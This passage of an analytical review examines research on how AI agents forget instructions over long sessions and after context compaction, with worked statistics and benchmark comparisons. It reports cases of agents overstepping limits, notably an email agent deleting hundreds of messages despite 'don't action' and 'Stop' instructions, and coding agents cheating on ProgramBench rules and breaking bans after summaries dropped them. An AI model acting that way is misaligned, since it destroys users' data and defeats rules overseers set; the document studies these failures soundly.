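Gamage summarises the decline as a Safe Turn Depth, the estimated turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. If tₖ is the last tested depth above 50%, tₖ₊₁ is the next one, and C is the compliance rate at each:

Safe Turn Depth = tₖ + (C(tₖ) − 0.5) ÷ (C(tₖ) − C(tₖ₊₁)) × (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

Mistral avoided bullet points in 16 of 30 reports at turn 10 (53.3%) and 11 of 30 at turn 13 (36.7%). If compliance fell steadily between those turns, it reached 50% a fifth of the way through, which gives a Safe Turn Depth of 10.6.

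The name overstates safety, since half the reports break the rule at this "safe" depth. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. By definition it should come from the runs with added tool descriptions, but the published figure of 7.1 for Qwen matches the runs without them. With the descriptions, Qwen never followed the rule in more than 13% of reports, so its rate never crossed 50%. Nemotron was below 50% at every depth in that condition, yet Gamage lists it as "> 25", the value meant for models that never fall below 50%. A user comparing models by this number alone would rank Nemotron among the most reliable.

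### Turns, tokens and content

In a regression over 4,004 runs, Gamage found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, while the number of turns had no measurable effect of its own. Much of the variation in length came from the tool descriptions, which raised the average context at turn 5 from 2,639 to 12,623 tokens. These descriptions added content as well as length, so the regression doesn't show that length alone caused the failures.

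The content of the descriptions mattered more than their length for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral monitoring descriptions were longer than the cloud descriptions, so they should have done at least as much harm if length were the cause. They accounted for only 38% of the additional failures in Gemini and none in Llama. Neither model is among the four with results for individual rules, so the cause of Mistral's decline remains unknown.

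A long context is also different from a long gap between instruction and probe. Agent programs usually put tool descriptions near the start of the prompt, so Gamage's extra tokens probably came before the rules, not between the rules and the probe. RealPref, a benchmark by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compares the two directly. In one version, 140,000 tokens of unrelated conversation are scattered through a user's history. In another, 35,000 are scattered and 105,000 come at the end, between the last trace of the preference and the question. Models followed preferences less well in the second version, even though the total was the same. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini showed the clearest decline with distance, partly because most of the other models scored poorly even in short contexts. Each result comes from a single run.

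SEQUOR also separates the age of a rule from the length of the conversation by having the user replace the rule every ten turns in some conversations. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long conversation did not stop the models from following a new rule. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn, so a long conversation did seem to make the models stop following a new rule sooner.

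Other instructions in the conversation can also affect the result. When users added rules until three were in force, average accuracy in SEQUOR fell by 63% over the conversation. But an answer counts as correct only if it satisfies all the current rules, so accuracy would fall somewhat even if the model followed each rule as reliably as before. For example, a model that independently follows each of three rules 90% of the time satisfies all three in about 73% of its answers. Zhao and colleagues scored only the first preference and found instead that Claude 3 Sonnet followed it more often when the conversation contained further preferences on other topics. They suggest that the additional preferences drew the model's attention to preferences in general.

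For an agent, distance also includes the work it has done. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models sequences of 2 to 32 dependent operations, such as updates to account balances, in three forms:

- one operation per turn, with the full history
- one operation per turn, with a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state
- all operations in a single message

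Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of a correct final result fell by about 36% with the full history, about 33% with all operations in one message, and 50% with the shortened history. The first two rates are statistically indistinguishable. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier work, and that loss could have outweighed the benefit of a shorter context. These tasks also differ from tests of whether an agent follows an instruction, because one arithmetic mistake makes every later balance wrong, while an agent that edits `config.yaml` once can still leave it alone the next time.

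### Time to the first violation

Testing separate runs at several depths shows how many agents comply at each depth, but not when a particular agent first broke the rule. The time to that first violation can be studied with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. This requires checking compliance every time the rule applies within the same run.

The central quantity is the hazard rate, the probability of a first violation at a given check among runs that have had none so far. Multiplying the chances of getting through each check gives the survival curve:

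hazard at check t = first violations at check t ÷ runs without an earlier violation that reach check t

survival to check t = (1 − hazard at check 1) × … × (1 − hazard at check t)

Suppose 100 agents work on the shop, and 20 edit the config file at the first task that needs a setting. The hazard is 20% and survival is 80%. Of the 80 remaining agents, 20 finish before another such task comes up. Six of the other 60 edit the file at the second such task, so the hazard there is 10% and survival falls to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

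The 20 runs that ended early are censored, so the tester knows they passed the first check but not whether they would have passed the second. Counting them as successes would give 74%, and leaving them out would give 67.5%. Survival analysis uses each run for as long as it was observed. This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of a violation. If developers tend to stop agents that are starting to go wrong, the remaining runs will make the agents look more reliable than they are.

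*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied the method to 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Runs in which the agent never took the small reward were counted as censored at step 20. Roughly one agent in six took the small reward.

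The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, and peaked both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Two models with the same overall failure rate could therefore need different precautions, such as a check after the first step for one and a reminder near the end for the other. Taking the reward early was allowed, so doing so did not violate an instruction, but the same analysis would work for a corrected error.

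Some agents never follow the correction, and including them would produce a high hazard at the first check for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which uses survival analysis to study how long models keep a correct answer when a user challenges it, includes only conversations that begin with a correct answer. A test of corrections can similarly include only agents that are confirmed to have followed the correction at first. Survival analysis stops at the first violation, so it cannot distinguish an agent that slips once from one that breaks the rule from then on.

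### Do instructions have a half-life?

If the hazard were the same at every step, survival would shrink by a constant factor per step, and the half-life alone would describe how long an instruction lasts. Some of the data fit this pattern. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25. An exponential curve through those two points has a half-life of 10.7 turns and gives 53, 44, 36 and 28% at the four depths in between. The observed values were 53, 37, 33 and 27%, a close fit for samples of 30.

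The half-life does not carry over to other models, rules or conditions. For Qwen on the same rule, it would be about 7.7 turns. Nemotron's compliance fell and then rose, and Gemma's did not fall. No half-life can be calculated for Mistral's incident number. In SEQUOR, the decline sped up after a replacement even though the models and the type of rule were the same. Some theoretical work still assumes a universal decline. *StateGate* (2026), a method for controlling agents, assumes that the probability of following any instruction approaches zero as the context grows. Zhu and Yuan's nearly flat results show no sign of this over 12 turns.

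Extrapolating from a short test is risky for the same reason. Mittal found that a constant success rate per step was the best of three simple models in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. On a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded in about 76% of runs with 16 links (0.87 × 0.87), but it succeeded in only 13%.

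The effect of earlier text on a model's internal states changes over time in different ways in different models. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) replayed the same actions with and without an earlier exchange in which the agent had written a plan, and compared the model's internal states. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference at the second action after the plan was about a quarter of the difference at the first. In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time. These results don't support a common rate of decay, though the size of the difference doesn't measure whether the agent follows the plan.

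Fitting a half-life to compliance also assumes that compliance falls to zero, when it should fall only to the level of an agent that never received the instruction. In the earlier invented example, uncorrected agents left the config file alone on 60 of 100 tasks. Suppose a correction brings compliance to 100%, and its effect then halves with every hour of work. Over two hours, the retention gain falls from 40 points to 20 and then 10, while compliance falls from 100% to 80% and then 70%. A tester who looked only at compliance would calculate a half-life of about three hours from the first drop and five from the second, and would wrongly conclude that the forgetting was slowing down.

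## Whether an instruction survives one compaction

A distant instruction is still in the agent's context, but compaction can remove it altogether. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported losing an instruction this way. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

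Yue said that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

A single incident can't establish the cause. Yue had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed something. A leftover instruction to be proactive could also have led to the deletions. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything" while the deletion was under way.

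### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a repeatable version of the incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and summarised its history with the prompt OpenClaw uses. The inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and compaction took place at 100,000 tokens. The user asked for suggested deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool with no approval step, and a script repeatedly prompted it to continue but never authorised a deletion.

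The researchers ran the agent 20 times up to the point of compaction and saved the summary and the mailbox each time. They continued from each checkpoint once with each of five phrases, such as "Keep going" and "Go on", which gave 100 sessions. They then repeated the 100 continuations with the rule restated in the first message after compaction.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 sessions, compared with 13 of 100 when the user had restated the rule.

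The two sessions in each pair start from the same checkpoint, so they have the same history, mailbox, summary and continuation phrase, and differ only in whether the rule is restated. Apart from chance variation in the model's output, restating the rule therefore caused the drop from 30 to 13. The comparison with the period before compaction is weaker evidence, because the agent had also seen more of the inbox after compaction, and no sessions continued past that point with the full history.

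Consistent with this, the agent deleted emails less often when the summary kept the rule. The rule was still in five of the 20 summaries, which were used in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Because the sessions shared only 20 different summaries, these percentages are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the same mechanism by editing a summary. Each of its nine tasks states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asks for the forbidden action. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

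Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the violation rate was 0% with the rule in the context, 30% after one compaction and 47% when the agent had never received the rule. On average, compaction removed much, but not all, of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received it (37%), though each figure comes from only 27 runs.

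Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. With GLM's summaries, violation rates were between 7% and 13% for all three models that acted on them. With DeepSeek's, they ranged from 33% to 93%. Chen attributes the failure to the summariser, not the agent. The agent evidently matters too, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries was 93% when DeepSeek acted on them and 33% when Claude did.

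### Five types of rule and three kinds of history

The inbox experiment covers one rule and one task. Wang and colleagues built a broader test suite, ConPact, which inserts a rule into a long history, compacts the history and checks what is left of the rule. It has 15 rules, three for each of five types of side constraint. The table gives one rule of each type and the later request that tests it.

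| Type | What it restricts | Example | Later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them | Email someone |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name | Write a cover letter |
| Process | How it reaches a result | Search the web before answering | Say who Shakespeare is |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units | Give the height of Mount Everest |
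| Output | The form of the response | Write numbers as words | Convert a temperature |

The histories are about 100,000 tokens long and come from three sources. Each chat history joins about 128 real ChatGPT conversations and contains 257 user messages on average. Each tool-use history joins about seven recorded tasks and contains nine user messages. Each research history is a single search in which the user writes once and the agent then works alone. There are 50 histories of each kind, which makes 750 combinations with the 15 rules.

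In the standard version, the rule comes at the end of the user's first message, after the words "For the rest of this session". Other versions put it in the middle or in the last message, repeat it, leave out the opening phrase or add "This is an important constraint".

Most of the results come from six compaction methods. One keeps only the last five turns, and another, LLMLingua-2, deletes words until 500 tokens remain. In the other four, an open-weight language model writes a summary using one of two prompts. Anthropic's prompt calls for anything that would help to continue the task. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, also has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, a proprietary model, separately on histories of 220,000 tokens.

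### Why 54% compliance can mean that little was kept

Wang and colleagues first use GPT-5.4 to check recall, meaning whether the summary still states the rule. A person labelled 50 summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched. A second model agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5% of 1,985 cases.

They then test compliance by having gpt-oss-120b choose between two actions, regardless of which method wrote the summary. For the rule against sending emails, the user asks the agent to tell Sarah that they will be late, and the model chooses between drafting the email and sending it.

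A model that has never seen the rule will still pick the compliant option about half the time. The researchers therefore run each probe in four contexts:

- the full history without the rule
- the full history with the rule
- the summary of the history that contained the rule
- a summary with the rule added after it, immediately before the probe

The first context supplies the baseline and the last an upper bound. Effective retention places the compacted result between the two:

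effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) ÷ (compliance with the rule added after the summary − compliance without the rule)

The numerator corresponds to the retention gain, and the denominator is the largest gain the test allows. The result is therefore 0 if compliance is the same as without the rule and 1 if it is the same as when the user has just stated the rule.

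Take gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt on the research histories. After compaction, the model chose the compliant option in 53.9% of the 750 probes. Without the rule it did so in 49.1%, and with the rule added after the summary in 94.5%:

(53.9 − 49.1) ÷ (94.5 − 49.1) = 4.8 ÷ 45.4 = 10.6%

The instruction produced about 36 additional compliant answers out of about 340 possible. A reader who saw only the 53.9% might think the model had kept half of its instructions.

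Even 10.6% may be too high. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the inserted rules but still scored 7.8% effective retention on the same histories, so a method can score a few per cent without any rule in the context. This is probably because the baseline was measured after a history of 100,000 tokens and the other scores after a text of a few hundred, and the model may choose differently after a short text. A summary of the history without the rule would be a fairer baseline.

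Compaction caused only part of the shortfall. With the full history and the rule still in its first message, compliance on the research histories was 70.7%. On the same scale, that is (70.7 − 49.1) ÷ 45.4, or 48%. Distance alone therefore reduced the rule's effect to about half of what was possible, and compaction reduced it further, to about a tenth.

Compaction even helped some models. When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered the probes on the tool-use histories, it followed the rule in 45.7% of cases given the full history and 59.8% given the summary. It scored 44.5% without the rule, so the rule had barely affected its answers when it had the full history.

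The two-option format does not seem to cause the loss. In another test with six of the rules, the model wrote its own replies and tool calls. It complied in 27.8% of cases without the rule, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% when the rule was added after the summary. These figures exclude replies the judge could not classify. Depending on how one counts those, effective retention is between −9.4% and 8.5%.

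### How many rules the summaries kept

The table gives the percentage of rules that were still in the compacted text. The last column covers rules that people wrote themselves in descriptions of software problems on GitHub.

| Compaction method | Chat | Tool use | Research | Natural rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 27.4 |
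| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0 | 36.3 | 19.6 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 | not tested |

Wang and colleagues report that compaction kept 17% of the inserted rules on average. This is the unweighted mean of the 24 figures in the first three columns, and it depends heavily on which methods are included. GPT-5.4-mini kept 50% on average and the other six methods kept 6%, although the histories GPT-5.4-mini summarised were more than twice as long.

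The compaction prompt can matter as much as the model. On the research histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26% of the rules with Anthropic's prompt and 98% with the Pi prompt, which has a place to write them down. On the chat histories, the Pi prompt did worse, and the experiment doesn't establish why. In those histories, the summariser had to pick out one sentence from the first of several hundred user messages, most of which were about something else.

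The natural rules come from 126 recorded runs in which coding agents worked on the problems. For example, one user told the agent to ignore error messages about tracing data that the program couldn't send. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Most methods still kept a larger share of them than of the inserted rules, partly because the agents sometimes repeated a rule while they worked. This repetition allowed a method that keeps only the last five turns to preserve 17.5% of the natural rules.

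Compliance with the natural rules after compaction was between 80% and 86%, but the model would probably have chosen most of the compliant answers without seeing the rules. LLMLingua-2 kept only 0.8% of the rules and still reached 80.2% compliance. Effective retention could not be calculated here because the agents had worked under the rules from the start, so the rules had influenced every version of the history.

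### Length, position and wording

Summaries keep more rules when the history is short. On tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, they kept up to about 90% of the rules. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, the share was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Average summary length grew only from 533 tokens for the shortest histories to 631 for the longest, so ten times as much material had to fit in almost the same space.

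Space is not the whole explanation, as the results for position suggest. These are the percentages of rules kept by the same model and prompt on the tool-use histories:

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59 | 36 |
| Middle | 70 | 57 |
| Last user message | 81 | 80 |

Rules in the last message did not also benefit from a shorter history, as they should have if rules were lost mainly for lack of space. Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the very end. Distance would then affect the model both when it acts on a rule and when it decides what to include in the summary. In the web shop, a ban on editing the config file would be more likely to survive if the developer had typed it just before compaction than two hours earlier.

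Very short summaries lose rules for lack of space. When Chen cut the permitted length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Saying that a rule is lasting or important helps to a limited extent. On the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt kept 9.1% of rules given without an introduction. This rose to 18.5% with "For the rest of this session", 22.0% with "This is an important constraint" and 24.1% with both. Repeating an instruction also helps, though few users would do so even ten times. In a test on the chat histories, most of the improvement came within the first ten repetitions, and there was little more after about 30.

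Preferences tended to survive best and process rules worst. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the preferences, averaged over the three kinds of history. This ranking is uncertain because each type of rule contains only three rules, and most of the advantage for preferences comes from the research histories. On the tool-use histories, information rules survived slightly more often than preferences (53% against 51%).

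Chen found a larger difference between rules a model would follow anyway and rules it could not guess. After compaction, violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose by 6 points. Omitting a safety norm from the summary can have little effect because the model often refuses without being told. A ban on editing the shop's config file is an arbitrary policy, since the model's training would give it no reason to treat that particular file as off limits.

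### Keeping the rules in a separate list

A rule can fail to take effect because it isn't recognised as lasting, the summary omits it, or the agent ignores it. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by keeping the rules outside the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any instruction it judges to be lasting to a registry, a list that the agent program stores apart from the conversation. Once the conversation is compacted, the program places this list after the summary.

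| History | Rules in the summary | Rules in the registry | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and registry | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The figures are averages over the six methods other than GPT-5.4-mini. A nine-billion-parameter model recognised more than 90% of the rules, and gpt-oss-120b followed nearly all of them when it could read them next to the probe. Most of the loss must therefore happen when the summariser condenses the history.

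Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised the share of rules kept on the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are still far below the registry's 90.3%. Finding a rule while reading one message at a time seems much easier than finding the same sentence among 100,000 tokens.

Chen tried a similar remedy, in which the agent program reinserts the exact rule into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Rules also remained effective when they were in a system message, a part of the prompt that many agent programs don't compact.

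The conditions favoured the registry because the inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise, and the list came directly before the probe, so the agent had no further work during which it could lose track of the list. The 90% also counts only the rules that belonged on the list, not any instructions the small model added by mistake. Even a complete list would not guarantee compliance, since the agent in the inbox experiment broke a rule in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was restated after the summary.

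### From standing rules to corrections

The joined histories could exaggerate the loss, because a summariser given 128 unrelated conversations might reasonably treat an instruction in the first as finished. But the open-weight models kept at most 19.6% of the rules in the research histories, which were not joined. The choice of summarisers is a more serious limit. Salle and colleagues object that most of the models were open-weight and that the researchers cut the histories off at a fixed length. In their own sample of real coding sessions, compaction kept about 81% of the users' constraints.

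Inserting a rule into a finished recording is also artificial, because the agent in the recording never saw the rule and its later messages may break it. If the first message says to write every number as a word, and the agent then uses digits for 300 turns, a summariser has some reason to treat the rule as no longer in force. In a live session, the agent would probably have acknowledged the rule and followed it for a while, leaving the summariser more evidence that the rule applied.

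The inserted rules are standing instructions that a user gives in advance. Some corrections also become standing instructions, but the user gives them after a mistake. The developer in the web shop objects after the agent has edited `config.yaml`. This probably happens well into the session, and the later position should help the rule survive. The repair also leaves a trace in the code and perhaps in the summary, though that trace may not include the ban itself.

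Corrections are also often less explicit. The registry would probably miss "That's wrong, put it back", because its small model is prompted to leave out one-off corrections and discard doubtful cases. None of the ConPact rules was given in response to an error, so the suite can't show whether compaction preserves corrections better or worse than instructions given in advance. A direct test would compact a session in which the agent had made an error and fixed it, then continue from the same checkpoint with and without the developer's correction restored to the summary.

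## Repeated compaction in long tasks and real sessions

A long task may fill the context window ten or twenty times. Each time, the model compacts the context by summarising the previous summary and the work done since, without seeing the original conversation. Salle and colleagues found that compaction in such tasks barely affected the scores of the models with the largest windows, but the summaries lost more and more of the task's rules.

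### Task scores with more and less compaction

Every agent ran in OpenCode, an open-source agent program, so the researchers could change the model and the compaction method and keep everything else the same. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by training it. The samples are small: three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs for each setting.

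The researchers triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. Opus and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

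At the lowest threshold, Salle and colleagues also compared five methods:

- The agent's own model writes a summary, which is the default.
- The program also replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder.
- The program also saves the full history to a file that the agent can open later.
- The program removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

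None of the alternatives beat the default. Removing the reasoning and using the smaller model each lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but neither clearly affected Opus. Saving the full history to disk did not improve any model's PaperBench score, and it lowered Codex's from 0.38 to 0.24.

### Why losses accumulate

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, which OpenCode's summary replaces along with everything else. The summarisation prompt asks for constraints that should persist, yet the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average. The tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The models differed widely:

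| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The losses accumulate because only the first summariser can read the original rule. If its summary omits the rule, the next summariser has no text from which to restore it. Suppose that k₁ is the share of rules that the first compaction keeps, k₂ the share of the surviving rules that the second keeps, and so on. If nobody restates a lost rule, then:

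share left after n compactions = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

If a summariser keeps 90% of the remaining rules at each compaction, 59% of the original rules are left after five compactions and 35% after ten. A user can restore a lost rule by repeating it, and an agent can restore it by re-reading it in an instruction file.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project constraints, such as a client's ban on the Redis database, in an 88-turn conversation. They then summarised it three times, with more work between the rounds. After the first, second and third rounds, 91%, 62% and 46% of the constraints remained. The second round kept 68% of the constraints that had survived the previous round, and the third kept 74%. If every round had kept 91%, 75% would have remained at the end. Lack of space may explain the heavier later losses, since the last summary was 31 times shorter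 than the text it replaced. If that text was the original conversation of 23,000 characters, the summary had about 740 characters, or 37 for each constraint.

The ProgramBench averages may exaggerate how much any one run loses over time, because they mix models. Codex compacted far more often than Opus at the lowest threshold, so most of the latest summaries probably came from Codex. The average of 2.65 missing rules in the thirtieth summary is close to Codex's average over all its summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 may therefore reflect which runs lasted long enough to compact 30 times.

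A recent event may influence an agent less when the agent reads a summary of it than when it reads the event word for word. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The researchers gave an agent different versions of the same history and compared its next actions with those it chose after reading the full history. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of actions, the difference was 0.149 when the agent read an old summary followed by the new events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when the events were missing. By this measure, summarising the new events removed about 60% of the influence they had when the agent read them word for word. A correction is this kind of event, since it should change what the agent does next.

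### What the agent can look up again

Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's work stays on disk. After compaction, the agent can check its progress by reading its files, but it can't use them to recover a rule that exists only in the conversation. Most benchmark scores don't depend on such rules, so an agent could lose every instruction about how to work and still get full marks.

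*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the part of this argument about files. The researchers stopped successful runs partway through, restored the files as they stood at that point and let an agent finish the task. On coding tasks stopped three quarters of the way through, agents with neither the history nor a summary succeeded 72% of the time from the restored files, compared with 16% from the original, unedited files. When agents did receive a summary, average success on coding tasks rose from 64% for compaction a quarter of the way through to 86% at three quarters. On web searches, where the evidence exists only in the conversation, it fell from 53% to 35%.

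Salle and colleagues studied what happens when users do intervene, using 44 recorded coding sessions from SWE-chat, each with at least one compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when the session was compacted. Another pass checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints overall, or 24.5% according to a second judge.

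The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction. The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build. They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may change (e.g. "Do not touch the config file"). These categories are small. The summaries dropped 14 of 39 process instructions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 52%.

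The researchers see this pattern as a prediction of the compaction-friendly account, but the account predicts it only with a further assumption. A summary would not have to include a feature that the agent can look up on disk, yet summaries kept 94% of such requirements. The researchers' other suggestion, that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, fits better. The agent needs to know which feature to build next, but it can continue without remembering a ban on editing one file.

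### Lost rules and broken rules

A missing rule does no harm if the agent would have followed it anyway or has already broken it. In their main text, Salle and colleagues report that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Their counts for individual models support this only for Opus, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of 12 cheating runs, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and 0 of 10 for Codex.

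In most of the GPT models' cheating runs, the latest summary lacked the rule that the agent went on to break. That alone is weak evidence that the omissions led to the cheating, because these models' summaries lacked most of the rules most of the time. The researchers therefore looked at 60 runs that had broken no rule before the first compaction. In these runs, the agent broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the latest summary omitted that rule, and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary kept it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also partly between models, because the GPT models produced most of the summaries without rules.

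The real sessions gave a similar result. Among the instructions that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). Chance could explain this gap too.

These results are consistent with the experiments in *Governance Decay*, where removing a rule from a summary caused violations. In those tasks, the agent was asked to take the forbidden action, so every run gave it a chance to break the rule. On ProgramBench, agents rarely broke a rule in any one stretch of work, even when the rule was missing, so a reminder could prevent few violations.

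Scoring can also hide rule violations. Average scores on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench stayed within 0.07 of each task's mean however often the agent compacted. When the researchers gave a score of zero to every run that had broken a rule, the average fell from 0.03 below the mean with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more compactions. But runs with more compactions were also longer, so the agent had more time to break a rule.

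### Reconciling 81% and 17%

In the real sessions, 81% of constraints remained after a compaction, while Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of the rules they had inserted into recorded histories. The table breaks down both averages. Its ProgramBench rows show the share of rules kept, averaged over all compactions, whereas the text above reports the rules missing.

| Setting | Summariser | Instructions | Kept |
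|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rules | Six methods, mostly open-weight models | One rule in the first message | 6% |
| Inserted rules | GPT-5.4-mini | One rule in the first message | 50% |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.3-Codex | Three rules in the first message | 9% |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.4 | Three rules in the first message | 41% |
| ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Three rules in the first message | 83% |
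| Real sessions | Claude Code | All 269 constraints | 81% |
| Real sessions | Claude Code | All except feature requirements | 74% |

The model that writes the summary probably accounts for much of the gap. On ProgramBench, the share kept ranged from 9% to 83%, even though the program, prompt and rules were the same. Codex compacted more often than Opus, which would lower its average, but differences in the number of compactions are unlikely to explain the whole range.

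The kind of instruction explains less of the difference. Wang and colleagues tested side constraints, which don't change the goal of the task, so their test didn't include feature requirements. Excluding feature requirements, 74% of instructions survived in the real sessions. Process instructions and scope exclusions, the closest match to side constraints, survived about 64% of the time.

The histories differ too. Wang and colleagues stated each rule once, at the start of a history of 100,000 tokens or more, and many of their histories joined separate conversations on similar topics. Real users give instructions throughout a session, sometimes shortly before compaction, and they or the agent may repeat them. Stating a rule later and repeating it both helped in the controlled tests. Using real instructions alone doesn't remove the gap, because the same weak summarisers kept at most 28.6% of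 the rules that people had written in software problem reports.

Nobody has run the same summariser on both sets of histories, so the size of each effect is unknown. The real sessions are the closer guide for someone using Claude Code, but 81% is too high an estimate for prohibitions. If summaries kept 63% of scope exclusions each time, a quarter would survive three compactions without a reminder (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63). The true figure could be higher, because an instruction clear enough to survive one summary may be more likely to survive the next.

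### Checking whether a fixed error comes back

Checking whether the summary includes a correction tests recall. To test whether compaction makes the agent repeat the error, a tester can save the agent's state just after a fix and continue from it several times, with and without compaction.

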